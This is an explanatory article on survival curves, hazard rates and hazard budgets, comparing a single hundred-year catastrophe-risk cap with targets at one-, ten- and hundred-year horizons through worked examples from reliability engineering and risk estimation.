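# Survival targets at several time horizons compared with a single-horizon risk cap

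## What are a survival curve, a hazard rate and a risk target?

A risk target is a limit on the chance of catastrophe a plan may carry. Conservation biologists, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities all set such limits, usually over a stated length of time, because a 5% chance of disaster this week is far worse than a 5% chance spread over a century. The mathematics behind these limits is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long something lasts before a given event ends it. Engineers call much the same subject reliability theory. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to know what to charge.

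Two imaginary plans each carry a 5% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years, where a catastrophe is something that can happen only once, such as an extinction. Under the early plan, 4.9 percentage points of that risk fall in the first year and the other 0.1 is spread over the remaining ninety-nine. Under the late plan, only 0.1 points fall in the first ninety years and the other 4.9 fall in the last decade.

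One argument for a rule that treats these plans the same is that both give a 95% chance of reaching the end of the century. That chance may be all someone cares about, perhaps because most of what they value lies beyond the century. One argument for treating the plans differently is that much more of the century would be lost to a catastrophe in year one than to one in year 95, when only five years remain. Another is that the late plan leaves ninety years for people to discover that the last decade is dangerous and do something about it, whereas nearly all of the early plan's risk falls in the first year.

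A rule that gives only a percentage and a final date can't capture any of this. To describe the difference, we need a way to write down risk over time.

### The survival curve and the hazard rate

The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. For the early plan, it drops to 0.951 within a year and then declines very slowly to 0.95. For the late plan, it stays at or above 0.999 for ninety years and then falls to 0.95 over the next ten. The two curves meet at year 100, and a limit on risk "within a century" uses only the value at that point.

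The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which catastrophe occurs at time t, given survival until then. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (Chen, 2025), which uses falls among elderly people as its worked example, gives the standard definition. If T is the time of the event, the definition starts with the probability that T lies in a short interval beginning at t, given that the event has not happened before t, and divides it by the interval's length. The hazard rate is the limit of this ratio as the length approaches zero.

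NIST compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading of 45 mph, which describes one instant and may change the next. As Chen points out, a hazard rate is therefore not a probability and can exceed 1. A constant hazard rate of 2 per year gives an 86% chance of catastrophe within a year. When the hazard rate is small, it nearly equals the one-year probability. The early plan's 4.9% chance of catastrophe in the first year corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.0502 per year, if the rate is steady within the year.

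The words "given survival until then" matter because, without them, a constant danger can appear to fall. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of catastrophe in its first year and, seen from today, a 25% chance in its second. Only half of the possible futures reach the second year, and half of those end during it, so anyone who reaches the second year still faces a 50% chance of catastrophe.

The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up from now to time t, which is the integral of h(u) from u = 0 to u = t. It relates to the hazard rate as distance travelled relates to speed.

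### From hazard to survival

One formula connects the two: S(t) = exp(−H(t)). Chen derives it in a few steps.

Cut the time from now to t into many short slices, each of length Δ. If no catastrophe has happened when a slice begins at time u, the chance of one during the slice is about h(u)Δ, so the chance of getting through it is about 1 − h(u)Δ. Surviving to time t means getting through every slice, and so the chances multiply:

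S(t) ≈ (1 − h(u₁)Δ) × (1 − h(u₂)Δ) × (1 − h(u₃)Δ) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a very small number x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, which leaves

ln S(t) ≈ −h(u₁)Δ − h(u₂)Δ − h(u₃)Δ − …

As the slices shrink, the approximation becomes exact and the right-hand side becomes −H(t). Undoing the logarithm gives S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that the whole survival curve determines the hazard rate at every moment, and vice versa.

 

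The chance of surviving several successive periods is the product of the chances for each period, even if the periods aren't independent, because each chance is already conditional on surviving the earlier periods. NIST has a similar-looking rule for machines, such as a computer that works only if both of its processors do. An engineer can multiply the processors' separate chances of survival, but only if they fail independently.

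By the same reasoning, annual risks do not simply add up, because each year's risk applies only to the futures that have lasted that long. With a 1% risk every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%, so the total risk is 63.4%, whereas adding the annual risks would give 100%. Addition is a good approximation when the total is small. For example, a risk of 0.05% a year for a century adds up to 5%, and the true figure is 4.88%.

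Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, uses this multiplication to set an upper limit on the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he argues that natural extinction risk could hardly be 1% per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in 540 million. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Ord answers the objection that only survivors can look back on such a record by pointing out that other species typically last about 10,000 centuries. His own best guess for natural risk is around one in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity about an 82% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries.

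### A target is a test that a plan passes or fails

A risk target is a constraint that sets a minimum probability of survival. If the minimum is 95% over a century, a plan with a 94.9% chance of survival fails however much good it would do, and a plan with a 99% chance satisfies the target no better than one with 95%. Someone still has to choose among the plans that pass, using whatever other criteria they like.

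Maximizing expected value instead treats survival as a weight on reward, so a large enough reward can make up for a low probability of survival. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives an objective of this kind for a learning agent whose task may end at a random time. The objective is the sum of the rewards at each moment, each multiplied by S(t), the probability that the task is still going at time t.

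The average waiting time until an event equals the area under its survival curve, and cutting that area off at year 100 gives the average number of catastrophe-free years within the century. For the two imaginary plans, this is about 95.1 years for the early plan and 99.7 for the late one. If every such year is worth the same, and nothing after the century counts, expected value favours the late plan. The early plan would have the higher expected value if it made each year 6% more valuable, but a survival constraint does not let more valuable years make up for a lower chance of survival.

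Planners can apply a constraint without assigning a value to the catastrophe, which is helpful when the catastrophe is extinction. Its main weakness is its sharp cutoff, where a trivial difference in probability decides whether a plan is acceptable.

### Hazard budgets and the 1/10/100 target

Suppose a rule requires a probability of at least s of surviving to some date. Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), a plan meets the rule exactly when its cumulative hazard by that date is no more than the hazard budget, −ln(s). A 95% requirement gives a budget of −ln(0.95), or about 0.0513, slightly more than the 5% chance of catastrophe it allows.

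Converting a probability to a hazard budget is useful because hazards add. A plan with a hazard of 0.01 in one decade and 0.02 in the next has used 0.03 of its budget, with no correction for futures that ended in the first decade. For small risks the budget and the probability are nearly the same, but over longer periods or at higher risks the gap becomes large. A 50% survival requirement allows a 0.5 probability of failure, but its budget is 0.693.

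A target can contain several such requirements. The running example is the 1/10/100 target, which requires a survival probability of at least 99.9% over one year, 99% over ten years and 95% over a hundred years. Each pair of a time and a minimum probability is a horizon condition, and a plan has to meet all of them. The numbers are illustrative.

| Horizon | Minimum survival | Hazard budget, −ln(s) | Equivalent constant annual rate |
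|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.100% |
| 10 years | 99% | 0.01005 | 0.1005% |
| 100 years | 95% | 0.0513 | 0.0513% |

The last column divides each budget by its number of years. NIST calls this quantity an average failure rate and notes that engineers can use it as a specification or target for an interval. Because it is only an average, a plan can stay within a budget with a hazard rate that is constant, rising or falling, and the rate may be far above the average for part of the time.

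The one-year, ten-year and hundred-year budgets overlap because they all start today. Any hazard in a plan's first year counts against all three, so adding them together would overstate the total hazard the plan is allowed.

A single-horizon cap of 5% over 100 years has the same hundred-year budget (0.0513) as the 1/10/100 target, but no other condition. Both imaginary plans use exactly that budget, so both meet the cap. The early plan fails the 1/10/100 target because it uses 0.0502 in its first year, about fifty times what the target allows by then. The late plan uses roughly 0.00001 in its first year and 0.0001 in its first ten, so it meets all the target's conditions.

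### Risk per year, per period and per event

These comparisons work only if the risk figures are in the same units. People state risk per year, per longer period or per event, and the three are easy to confuse.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, reports all but the first of these side by side. To get a starting estimate of the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction, he collects reference classes, which are sets of past or comparable cases. For each class he looks for the risk over ten years, the risk over fifty years and the risk per event, such as the risk from a single invention whenever it might materialize. He does this partly for convenience, since some dangers make more sense as annual rates and others as one-time gambles. He also sees reasons for both answers to the question about the early and late plans, since he thinks that what ultimately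 matters is whether a preventable catastrophe ever happens, whatever its timing, but allows that nearer risks may deserve more weight because people may be better able to prevent distant ones.

Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for extinction are 1.04% over ten years, 3.75% over fifty years and 4.98% per event. The fifty-year total is larger than the ten-year total, but it converts to a lower constant annual rate, about 0.076% compared with 0.105%. These figures are not very reliable. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and when he uses geometric means instead, the ten-year figure falls to about 0.007%.

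The per-event figures are the hardest to interpret. Freitas-Groff generally expects ten-year risk to be lower than fifty-year risk, and fifty-year risk to be lower than the total risk from an event, which may extend beyond fifty years. His own table departs from that order in places, which he attributes to the difficulty of defining an "event". For an AI incident that kills eight billion people, he gives 0.014% over ten years and 0.072% over fifty, but only about 0.0001% per invention, presumably because many AI systems arrive in a decade. For serious defects in consumer products, he gives 2.29% in all three categories, because a defect rate is measured per product and doesn't depend on the time horizon.

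Turning a per-event risk into a hazard rate requires knowing how often the event occurs. If an event occurs at random about once in ten years and carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each time, the hazard rate is about 0.1% per year. If the event happens only once, its date matters instead. A single experiment with a 2% chance of catastrophe uses −ln(0.98), or 0.0202, of the hazard budget on the day somebody runs it. With no other risk in the plan, the experiment fits the 5% cap on any day of the century, but it meets the 1/10/100 target only after the first ten years.

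## Which risk profiles does each kind of target permit?

The experiment in the last example carries all its risk on a single day. Most plans spread their risk over a longer time, so a fuller comparison needs risk profiles. A risk profile is the hazard rate as a function of time.

The table compares five risk profiles with the 5% cap over 100 years, the 1/10/100 target and, for contrast, a 0.1% cap over one year alone. Each risk in the first column is the chance of catastrophe within a year, given survival to the start of that year.

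| Plan | Survival to year 1 | Survival to year 10 | Survival to year 100 | 5% cap over 100 years | 1/10/100 target | 0.1% cap over 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0.0512% every year | 99.95% | 99.49% | 95.01% | passes | passes | passes |
| Rushed: 4% in year 1, then 0.01% a year | 96% | 95.91% | 95.05% | passes | fails | fails |
| Last-decade: nothing for 90 years, then 0.5% a year | 100% | 100% | 95.11% | passes | passes | passes |
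| Year-eleven: 4.9% in year 11, nothing otherwise | 100% | 100% | 95.10% | passes | passes | passes |
| Next-century: nothing for 100 years, then 10% a year | 100% | 100% | 100% | passes | passes | passes |

All five plans pass the hundred-year cap, and only the rushed plan fails the 1/10/100 target. Its first-year risk is forty times the permitted 0.1%, and its ten-year risk of 4.09% is about four times the permitted 1%.

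The steady plan only just passes. The constant rate that uses up the whole hundred-year budget rounds to 0.0513% a year, but a plan with a risk of exactly 0.0513% every year would fail, because its chance of surviving the century would be 94.998%, just below the 95% cutoff.

The one-year cap happens to sort these five plans the same way as the 1/10/100 target, but it places no limit on risk in year 2. A plan with no risk in its first year and a 90% risk in its second meets the one-year cap and fails both of the others.

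### A staircase over the cumulative hazard

The hundred-year cap limits only the cumulative hazard at year 100. It permits any distribution of that hazard across the century, so plans as different as the rushed one and the last-decade one both pass.

Spacecraft navigators use a rule of this kind for planetary protection, the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to places such as Mars. Part of this effort is keeping the chance of an accidental crash low. According to the slides *Planetary Protection*, navigators multiply the probability that the craft is on a collision course at a given time by the probability that it stays on that course, then add up the results from year 0 to year 50. The mission complies if the total is low enough, whether the danger comes in the second year or the forty-ninth.

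Several horizons restrict the plan more, and the reason is that cumulative hazard can never fall. A limit at year 10 therefore also covers every earlier date, since a plan that had already exceeded the limit in year 6 would still exceed it in year 10. Under the 1/10/100 target, the cumulative hazard can be at most

- 0.0010 at any time up to the end of year 1,
- 0.01005 at any later time up to the end of year 10,
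- 0.0513 at any later time up to the end of year 100,

and after that there is no ceiling. On a graph, these ceilings form a staircase. A plan meets the target exactly when its cumulative hazard stays on or below the staircase the whole way. The hundred-year cap has one long step at 0.0513.

The staircase limits early risk but leaves timing free within each step. A plan that takes no risk for ten years may use the entire hundred-year budget on the first day of year 11, and the year-eleven plan nearly does this. About 80% of the hundred-year budget first becomes available at the ten-year mark. The staircase sets no limit after year 100, and the next-century plan has only a 35% chance of surviving the ten years that follow. Any target with a last date has this problem.

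Risk budget that a plan doesn't use in one step carries forward to the next, but the plan can't recover budget it has used. Rules with several periods don't always make this clear. For example, an older NASA directive, which the National Academies' *Current Mars Planetary Protection Categories and Bioburden Requirements* reproduces, sets limits for cruise stages, the part of a spacecraft that carries a lander to Mars. Their probability of avoiding Mars must be at least 0.99 for 20 years after launch, and at least 0.95 "for the period 20-50 years after launch".

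If the 0.95 target counts from launch, the rule limits cumulative risk at each horizon, and the total chance of impact over fifty years can't exceed 5%. If it covers only the thirty years from year 20, given no impact before then, each period has a separate risk limit. A mission that used both limits in full would have a survival probability of 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05%, and a total risk of 5.95%. The wording fits either reading. A mission that misses the probability targets can still comply by carrying no more than 500,000 bacterial spores. NASA (2024) now refers mission planners to a newer technical standard for its Mars landing requirements.

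### When an extra condition adds nothing

Adding a horizon to a survival target doesn't always make the target stricter. Suppose a target requires 99% survival over one year and 99% survival over ten. Any plan that meets the ten-year condition also meets the one-year condition, because surviving ten years requires surviving the first.

In general, a condition is redundant if a later one requires equal or higher survival. Write the earlier condition as survival of at least s₁ at time t₁, and the later one as survival of at least s₂ at time t₂, where s₂ is at least as large as s₁. The survival curve can only fall or stay level, so for any plan that meets the later condition

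S(t₁) ≥ S(t₂) ≥ s₂ ≥ s₁,

and the plan meets the earlier condition too.

The reverse also holds. If every later condition requires less survival than s₁, some plan fails the condition at t₁ and meets all the others. One such plan has a single risk, just before t₁ and after any earlier horizons, that lowers survival to the highest level any later condition requires. Survival is 100% at the earlier horizons and stays at the lower level from t₁ on, so the plan meets every condition except the one at t₁. If there are no later conditions, the risk can lower survival to any level below s₁.

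A target without redundant conditions must therefore require a lower probability of survival at each longer horizon. The 1/10/100 target does this, requiring 99.9%, 99% and 95%, and each of its conditions excludes plans that the other two allow. A plan whose only risk is 0.5% in its first year fails only the one-year condition. A plan whose only risk is 3% in year 5 fails only the ten-year condition, and one whose only risk is 10% in year 50 fails only the hundred-year condition.

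Applying this test to annual rates can give the wrong answer. The hundred-year condition has the lowest equivalent constant rate of the three, at 0.0513% a year, yet the year-1 and year-5 examples both satisfy it. Relying on the lowest rate works only for certain families of hazard, such as constant hazards.

### A condition at every date

Targets at several horizons leave a plan free to choose when it takes risk between one horizon and the next, but adding horizons reduces this freedom. With a target at the end of every year, a plan could postpone risk for at most a year before the next target applied. In the limit, there is a target at every moment, and the minimum probabilities form a benchmark survival curve. A plan passes if its survival curve never falls below the benchmark.

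Economists and statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement by a new one* (2026), a paper on replacing worn machine parts, gives the standard definition. One random time is smaller than another if its survival function is at or below the other's at every t. For a risk target, this means that the plan is at least as likely as the benchmark to last beyond any given date.

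A natural benchmark for the 5% cap is a constant hazard that spreads the 5% risk evenly over the century. Survival under the steady, last-decade and next-century plans stays at or above this benchmark through year 100. Survival under the rushed plan falls below it in the first year. The year-eleven plan passed the 1/10/100 target, but its survival drops to 95.1% in year 11, when the benchmark is still at 99.4%, and stays below the benchmark until about year 98.

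Real designs can dominate one another in this way. Bittner (2018), in *On Shape Calculus with Elliptic PDE Constraints in Classical Function Spaces*, simulated three versions of a small bent aluminium rod under repeated loading, whose dimensions differed in steps of 0.05 mm. The best version had a 95% chance of lasting about 188,000 load cycles before its first crack, compared with about 65,000 and 34,000 for the others. In her model, the three survival curves have the same shape and differ only in how far they stretch along the cycle axis, so the best rod is the most likely to survive at every number of cycles.

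Bittner and Gottschalk (2016), in *Optimal Reliability for Components under Thermomechanical Cyclic Loading*, distinguish comparing parts at every date from comparing them at one fixed time, such as the end of a warranty. A manufacturer that cares only about the warranty date could choose a part that lasts until then and fails soon afterwards, a practice they call "design to life". Requiring the part to be best at every date rules this out. The next-century plan is design to life on a larger scale.

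A result about dominance helps explain what each kind of target assumes. One plan dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of avoiding catastrophe up to every date. Suppose someone assigns a value to every possible date of catastrophe, never valuing a later date less than an earlier one. One plan dominates another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every such valuation. This holds because any such valuation can be built from steps, each adding a bonus for lasting beyond some date, and the dominating plan has at least as good a chance of earning every bonus.

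Comparing survival only at year 100 amounts to assigning a single bonus for lasting past the century and no value to any other date. Using the average time until catastrophe instead gives each additional year the same value. However much people disagree about the value of each year, they can still agree on a dominance requirement if they agree on the benchmark and prefer catastrophe later rather than sooner.

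Dominance doesn't stop a plan from concentrating its risk. Under the constant-hazard benchmark, a plan that takes no risk for fifty years may then take a 2.5% risk in a single afternoon, because the benchmark allows that much cumulative risk by then. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit the hazard rate itself, and Bittner and Gottschalk show that comparing hazard rates at every moment is stricter than dominance.

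The 1/10/100 target is itself a dominance requirement, and its benchmark is an unusual lottery over dates of catastrophe. The lottery gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at once, 0.9% just after the first anniversary, 4% just after the tenth and 95% just after the hundredth. Its survival curve is 99.9% up to year 1, 99% up to year 10, 95% up to year 100 and zero from then on, which is the staircase written in terms of survival. When a benchmark has only a few possible dates, checking a plan at those dates is enough, and *Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) describes how a dominance requirement can reduce to a finite list of conditions on probabilities. The lottery is also the worst plan that the 1/10/100 target permits, because every other permitted plan is at least as good for anybody who prefers catastrophe later.

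### Expected years within the century

The expected number of catastrophe-free years in the century, also used to compare the early and late plans, shows what the hundred-year cap leaves out. The worst plan the cap permits puts a 5% chance of catastrophe at the very start, which leaves 95 expected years. The same 5% leaves about 97.5 years if it is spread evenly over the century, and almost 100 if it comes at the very end. The cap treats all three plans alike, although the expected loss ranges from five years to almost none.

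Expected years for the plans in the table are about 97.5 for the steady plan, 95.6 for the rushed plan, 99.8 for the last-decade plan, 95.6 for the year-eleven plan and 100 for the next-century plan. The rushed and year-eleven plans differ by only about three weeks, yet one fails the 1/10/100 target and the other passes, which is hard to justify by expected years alone.

The minimum that each rule guarantees shows the same weakness. Under the cap, the worst permitted plan has 95 expected years. Under the 1/10/100 target it has

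(0.999 × 1) + (0.99 × 9) + (0.95 × 90) = 95.4,

so the one-year and ten-year conditions together add less than five months to the guarantee. Adding a condition of 97.5% survival at year 50 would raise it by a full year, to 96.4. Ten conditions at ten-year intervals, with minimum survival taken from the constant-hazard benchmark, would guarantee 97.2 expected years, and a condition at every moment would guarantee 97.5. Most of the benefit comes from having some conditions in the long middle of the century, and very little from going beyond a handful.

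The early conditions still serve a purpose. The ten-year condition ensures a 99% chance of having a decade to study the dangers ahead and change course, and counting years gives no extra weight to that opportunity.

Someone who cares mainly about years could put the average into the rule directly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint like this to train programs that control simulated walking bodies. The constraint sets a minimum on the probability of survival at a random time, with earlier times more likely than later ones, which is equivalent to a minimum on a weighted average of the survival curve. "Survival" here is a modelling device, and its probability falls whenever the program breaches a limit such as the force on a joint.

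If survival is averaged over time, with each year's weight 1% below the last, a 5% risk of catastrophe at the start gives an average of 95%. The same risk at the end of year 100 gives 98.2%. A minimum average of 97% would therefore exclude the first risk and permit the second. But an average guarantees less about later dates, because very high survival in the early years can make up for lower survival afterwards. With these weights, the 97% minimum guarantees only about 92% survival at year 100, and nothing after about year 350.

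A rule can also limit the expected years lost by each date. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) uses constraints of this form for investments, where a portfolio's average shortfall below any given level may not exceed that of a benchmark portfolio. If the date of catastrophe replaces the investment return, the simplest version compares a plan's expected years lost before each date t with the benchmark's. This is weaker than first-order dominance, since a plan that has saved years early on may later fall below the benchmark survival curve. If the constant-hazard benchmark continued past year 100, the last-decade plan's survival curve would fall below the benchmark's within months, but its expected years lost would remain lower until about year 134.

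### The case for the single cap

The single cap is easier to set and apply. It consists of two numbers, a date and a probability, whereas the 1/10/100 target has six. Somebody has to choose and defend each number and estimate the plan's risk at every horizon.

The single-horizon cap's other advantage is that planners can reduce risk whenever doing so is cheapest. Take a plan with a cumulative hazard of 0.03 in the first decade, almost none of it in the first year, and 0.04 over the next nine decades. Its total hazard of 0.07 must fall by 0.0187 to meet the hundred-year cap. Suppose that removing 0.01 of hazard costs $10 million in the first decade but only $2 million later, when the necessary technology is cheaper. Under the cap, the planners make all the reductions later and pay $3.7 million. Under the 1/10/100 target, they must reduce the first decade's hazard to 0.01005, which costs about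 $20 million. The extra $16 million cuts the risk in the first decade from 3% to 1%, but the plan meets the hundred-year condition either way.

The same reasoning applies whatever the costs are. Adding conditions can only reduce the number of permitted plans, so the best remaining plan, by the planners' own criteria, is never better than before and may be worse. The loss could be severe if taking some risk early is the only way to avoid a much greater danger later.

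Engineers who maintain ageing structures face the same choice about timing. In *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information and constraints*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) define a constraint on the probability of failure over a structure's whole operating life, which counts a failure the same whenever it happens. They simulated a ten-part network over fifty years and trained a program to decide each year which parts to inspect, repair or replace. When neither risk nor spending was capped, the best conventional policy in their comparison cost about 42% more than the trained program over the network's life.

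That result suggests that flexible schedules can be worth a lot, but it doesn't isolate the value of timing, because the program also had more options for which parts to repair and how. Other runs give some reassurance that flexibility doesn't lead to maintenance being bunched at one end of the schedule. When Andriotis and Papakonstantinou capped the total expected losses over the fifty years, with no limits for shorter periods, the program spread costs more evenly over time than it did under tight five-year spending limits.

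Minimizing total costs already led the program to avoid early failures, since a failure in an early year cost more, after discounting, than the same failure in a late one. A planner who counts the years lost to an early catastrophe will likewise avoid early risk under a single cap, unless there is a good reason to take it. The additional horizons are more useful when the people setting the target don't trust the planner to do that, for example because the planner gains from early risk while others bear it.

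## When does one horizon do the work of several?

A hundred-year cap permits a very dangerous first year as long as the other ninety-nine are safe enough. But many risks can't be concentrated in the early years. A steel bridge, for example, becomes more likely to fail as its metal ages. If planners know even roughly how the hazard rate changes over time, meeting the survival target at one horizon may guarantee meeting the targets at the others.

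### The bathtub curve

Reliability engineers often draw a product's hazard rate as a bathtub curve, which is high at both ends and low in the middle. The hazard rate falls at first, as units with manufacturing defects or shipping damage fail and drop out. It then stays steady for a long period, when failures happen by chance, and finally rises as parts wear out. Not every product follows this curve, and engineers need failure data from many units to tell whether a particular one does.

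A single late horizon can miss a high risk of early failure. Suppose a plan has a hazard rate of 0.4% in its first year, 0.02% a year until year 80 and 0.15% a year for the last twenty years. Its cumulative hazard over the century is 0.0498, so it meets the 5% cap with a survival probability of 95.1%. It also meets the ten-year condition of the 1/10/100 target, but its first-year risk is four times what the one-year condition allows.

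Manufacturers can reduce early failures by running new units for a while before selling them and discarding those that fail, so customers receive only units that have survived the dangerous period. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there are no spare units to discard.

### Rising average hazard

Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Tolerance and Confidence Limits for Classes of Distributions Based on Failure Rate*, classify lifetimes by how the hazard rate h(t) behaves. A lifetime has an "increasing failure rate" if h(t) never falls. A weaker property, "increasing failure rate average", requires that the average hazard up to time t, H(t)/t, never falls. Two corresponding classes require that h(t) or H(t)/t never rises. A lifetime with a constant hazard rate belongs to all four classes, so "rising" and "falling" here both include staying level.

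A rising hazard rate always produces a rising average, because each new year is at least as dangerous as the average of the years before it. The average can also rise while the hazard rate is falling, as long as the rate stays above the average so far.

Barlow and Proschan's example is a machine that runs as long as either a single part or a chain of parts is working. The chain stops when any of its parts fails. All the parts have the same constant hazard rate and fail independently. With ten parts in the chain, the machine's hazard rate starts at zero, because no single failure can stop it, then climbs to about 13% above the hazard rate of one part before falling back towards it. The peak comes from machines that have lost the single part and depend on the chain, which fails ten times as fast. Few of these last long, so nearly all the old machines still running depend on the single part.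 The machine's hazard rate averaged from the start rises throughout.

Birnbaum, Esary and Marshall (1966), in *A Stochastic Characterization of Wear-out for Components and Systems*, introduced the rising-average class because systems inherit the property from their components. If the components fail independently and each has a rising average hazard, then any "coherent" system (roughly, one that a working component never makes worse) built from them has one too. They also proved that this is the smallest class that systems inherit in this way and that includes components that don't wear out at all.

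For a risk target, the useful consequence is a bound on early risk. If a plan's average hazard never falls, then for any date t before a later date T

H(t)/t ≤ H(T)/T.

Multiplying by t gives H(t) ≤ (t/T) × H(T), so the plan has used no more than a proportional share of its hazard by time t. Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), this means

S(t) ≥ S(T)^(t/T).

A plan with 95% survival over 100 years therefore has a survival probability of at least 0.95^0.1, or 99.49%, over ten years and at least 0.95^0.01, or 99.95%, over one year. The 1/10/100 target requires only 99% over ten years and 99.9% over one year, so a plan that meets its hundred-year condition also meets the other two.

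The bound also holds at every other date up to year 100, so any plan that meets the cap does at least as well as the constant-hazard benchmark at each of those dates. The cap therefore guarantees about 97.5 expected catastrophe-free years, rather than 95.

For horizons of one, ten and a hundred years, an even weaker assumption is enough. The assumption, called "new better than used", is that a new unit is at least as likely to survive the next ten years, or any other period, as one already in use. It is one of the shape assumptions that can be used with the method in *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs whole lifetime distributions from inspections at a few fixed ages and uses the assumption to fill the gaps.

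For a plan, this means that no later decade is safer than the first, given survival to the start of that decade. A century contains ten decades, so the first accounts for at most a tenth of the century's cumulative hazard. By the same argument, the first year accounts for at most a hundredth. The bound is weaker for horizons that don't divide evenly into a century. At year 60, for example, it guarantees only the 95% survival that the cap already implies.

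### Falling average hazard

If the average hazard never rises, an early condition limits later risk instead:

S(T) ≥ S(t)^(T/t).

A 99.9% chance of surviving one year then guarantees 99.004% over ten years, just enough to meet the ten-year condition. Over a hundred years it guarantees only 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%, which is below the required 95%. Meeting the ten-year condition isn't enough either, since 99% over ten years guarantees only 90.4% over a hundred.

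When the average hazard falls over time, the 1/10/100 target reduces to its one-year and hundred-year conditions. Limiting first-year risk to about 0.051%, rather than 0.1%, could then replace both conditions, because it would guarantee 95% survival over the century.

When the average hazard only rises or only falls over time, comparing the conditions' equivalent constant annual rates reliably shows whether one is redundant, though this comparison can mislead for other plans. If the average hazard rises, a later condition makes an earlier one redundant when the later condition's rate is equal or lower. If it falls, an earlier condition makes a later one redundant when the earlier condition's rate is equal or lower.

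A falling average is natural when most of the danger comes from defects that show up early. Uncertainty alone can also produce one, since a mixture of constant hazards has a falling hazard rate, as *Revisiting Relations between Stochastic Ageing and Dependence for Exchangeable Lifetimes* (2019) notes.

A plan with a bathtub curve may have an average hazard that first falls and then rises. In the bathtub example above, the average hazard falls from 0.4% a year at the end of year 1 to about 0.025% at year 80, then rises to 0.05% by year 100. The average keeps falling long after the early failures are over, because the hazard rate in the steady period is still below the average so far.

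A plan that meets the hundred-year cap can fail the one-year or ten-year condition only if its first year or first decade is at least nearly twice as dangerous, per year, as the century as a whole. For a plan that uses its whole hundred-year budget, the early conditions are met as long as the hazard is no more than 1.95 times the century's annual average in the first year and 1.96 times that average over the first decade.

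### How quickly can the hazard rate fall?

The Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes in engineering, shows how much front-loading the cap can tolerate when the hazard rate changes smoothly. Its cumulative hazard is

H(t) = (t/η)^k.

The scale η is the time at which the cumulative hazard reaches 1, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened by then is 63%. The hazard rate rises over time if the shape k is above 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and falls if k is below 1.

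Suppose a plan uses exactly its hundred-year budget of 0.0513, so the probability of survival over the century is 95%. Its cumulative hazard after t years is then 0.0513 × (t/100)^k, where k is the only free parameter.

| Shape, k | Hazard rate | Risk over 1 year | Risk over 10 years | 1/10/100 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls steeply | 0.51% | 1.6% | fails both early conditions |
| 0.8 | falls | 0.13% | 0.81% | fails the one-year condition |
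| 0.9 | falls slowly | 0.08% | 0.64% | passes |
| 1 | constant | 0.05% | 0.51% | passes |
| 2 | rises | 0.0005% | 0.05% | passes |

To find where the plan starts to pass, set its first-year hazard against the one-year budget:

0.0513 / 100^k ≤ 0.0010.

With unrounded budgets, 100^k must be at least 51.27, so k must be at least about 0.855. The ten-year condition gives a lower threshold, about 0.708. A plan that uses the full hundred-year budget therefore meets all three conditions if k is at least about 0.855, even if its hazard rate falls over time.

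The ten-year condition is redundant for every Weibull plan, whether or not the plan uses its full budget. If the shape parameter is below 0.855, any plan that meets the one-year condition also meets the ten-year one. At 0.855 or above, any plan that meets the hundred-year condition does. The ten-year condition does rule out some less smooth risk profiles that the other two allow, such as a single 3% risk in year 5.

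At k = 0.5, a single hundred-year cap could still replace the targets at several horizons, but it would have to limit total risk over the century to just under 1% instead of 5%.

For metal fatigue, k is high. Bittner gives 1.5 to 4 as typical values and uses 2 for her simulated aluminium rods. One of those rods had a 95% chance of lasting about 65,000 load cycles without a crack. With k = 2, its chance of cracking within the first tenth of that period is only about 0.05%. A check at 65,000 cycles therefore also keeps the risk of earlier cracks low, if the model's shape is correct.

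### The most reliable design

Bittner, Gottschalk and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling, Minimizing and Managing the Risk of Fatigue for Mechanical Components*, ask when one date is enough for a related task, choosing the most reliable of several designs. "Most reliable" can mean having

- the lowest probability of failure by one chosen date,
- the lowest probability of failure by every date, or
- the lowest hazard rate at every moment.

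Assessing a design's risk of failure only at the date its warranty ends allows "design to life". Even a design with the lowest probability of failure by every date could have most of its risk concentrated in short periods, when people might face what Bittner and colleagues call "unethical hazards". Requiring the lowest hazard rate at every moment prevents this.

All three meanings pick out the same design if the designs have proportional hazards. This means that each design's hazard rate is a constant multiple of one shared baseline:

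h(t) = C × h₀(t).

The cumulative hazards are then proportional too. The design with the smallest C has the lowest probability of failure by any date and the lowest hazard rate at every moment. The baseline h₀ can have any shape, including a bathtub curve.

Bittner and colleagues also consider designs whose survival curves are stretched versions of one another along the time axis, like those of the aluminium rods. If a design's curve is stretched by a factor η, then S(t) = S₀(t/η). The design with the largest η is the most likely to last beyond any date, so comparing survival at one date is enough to find it.

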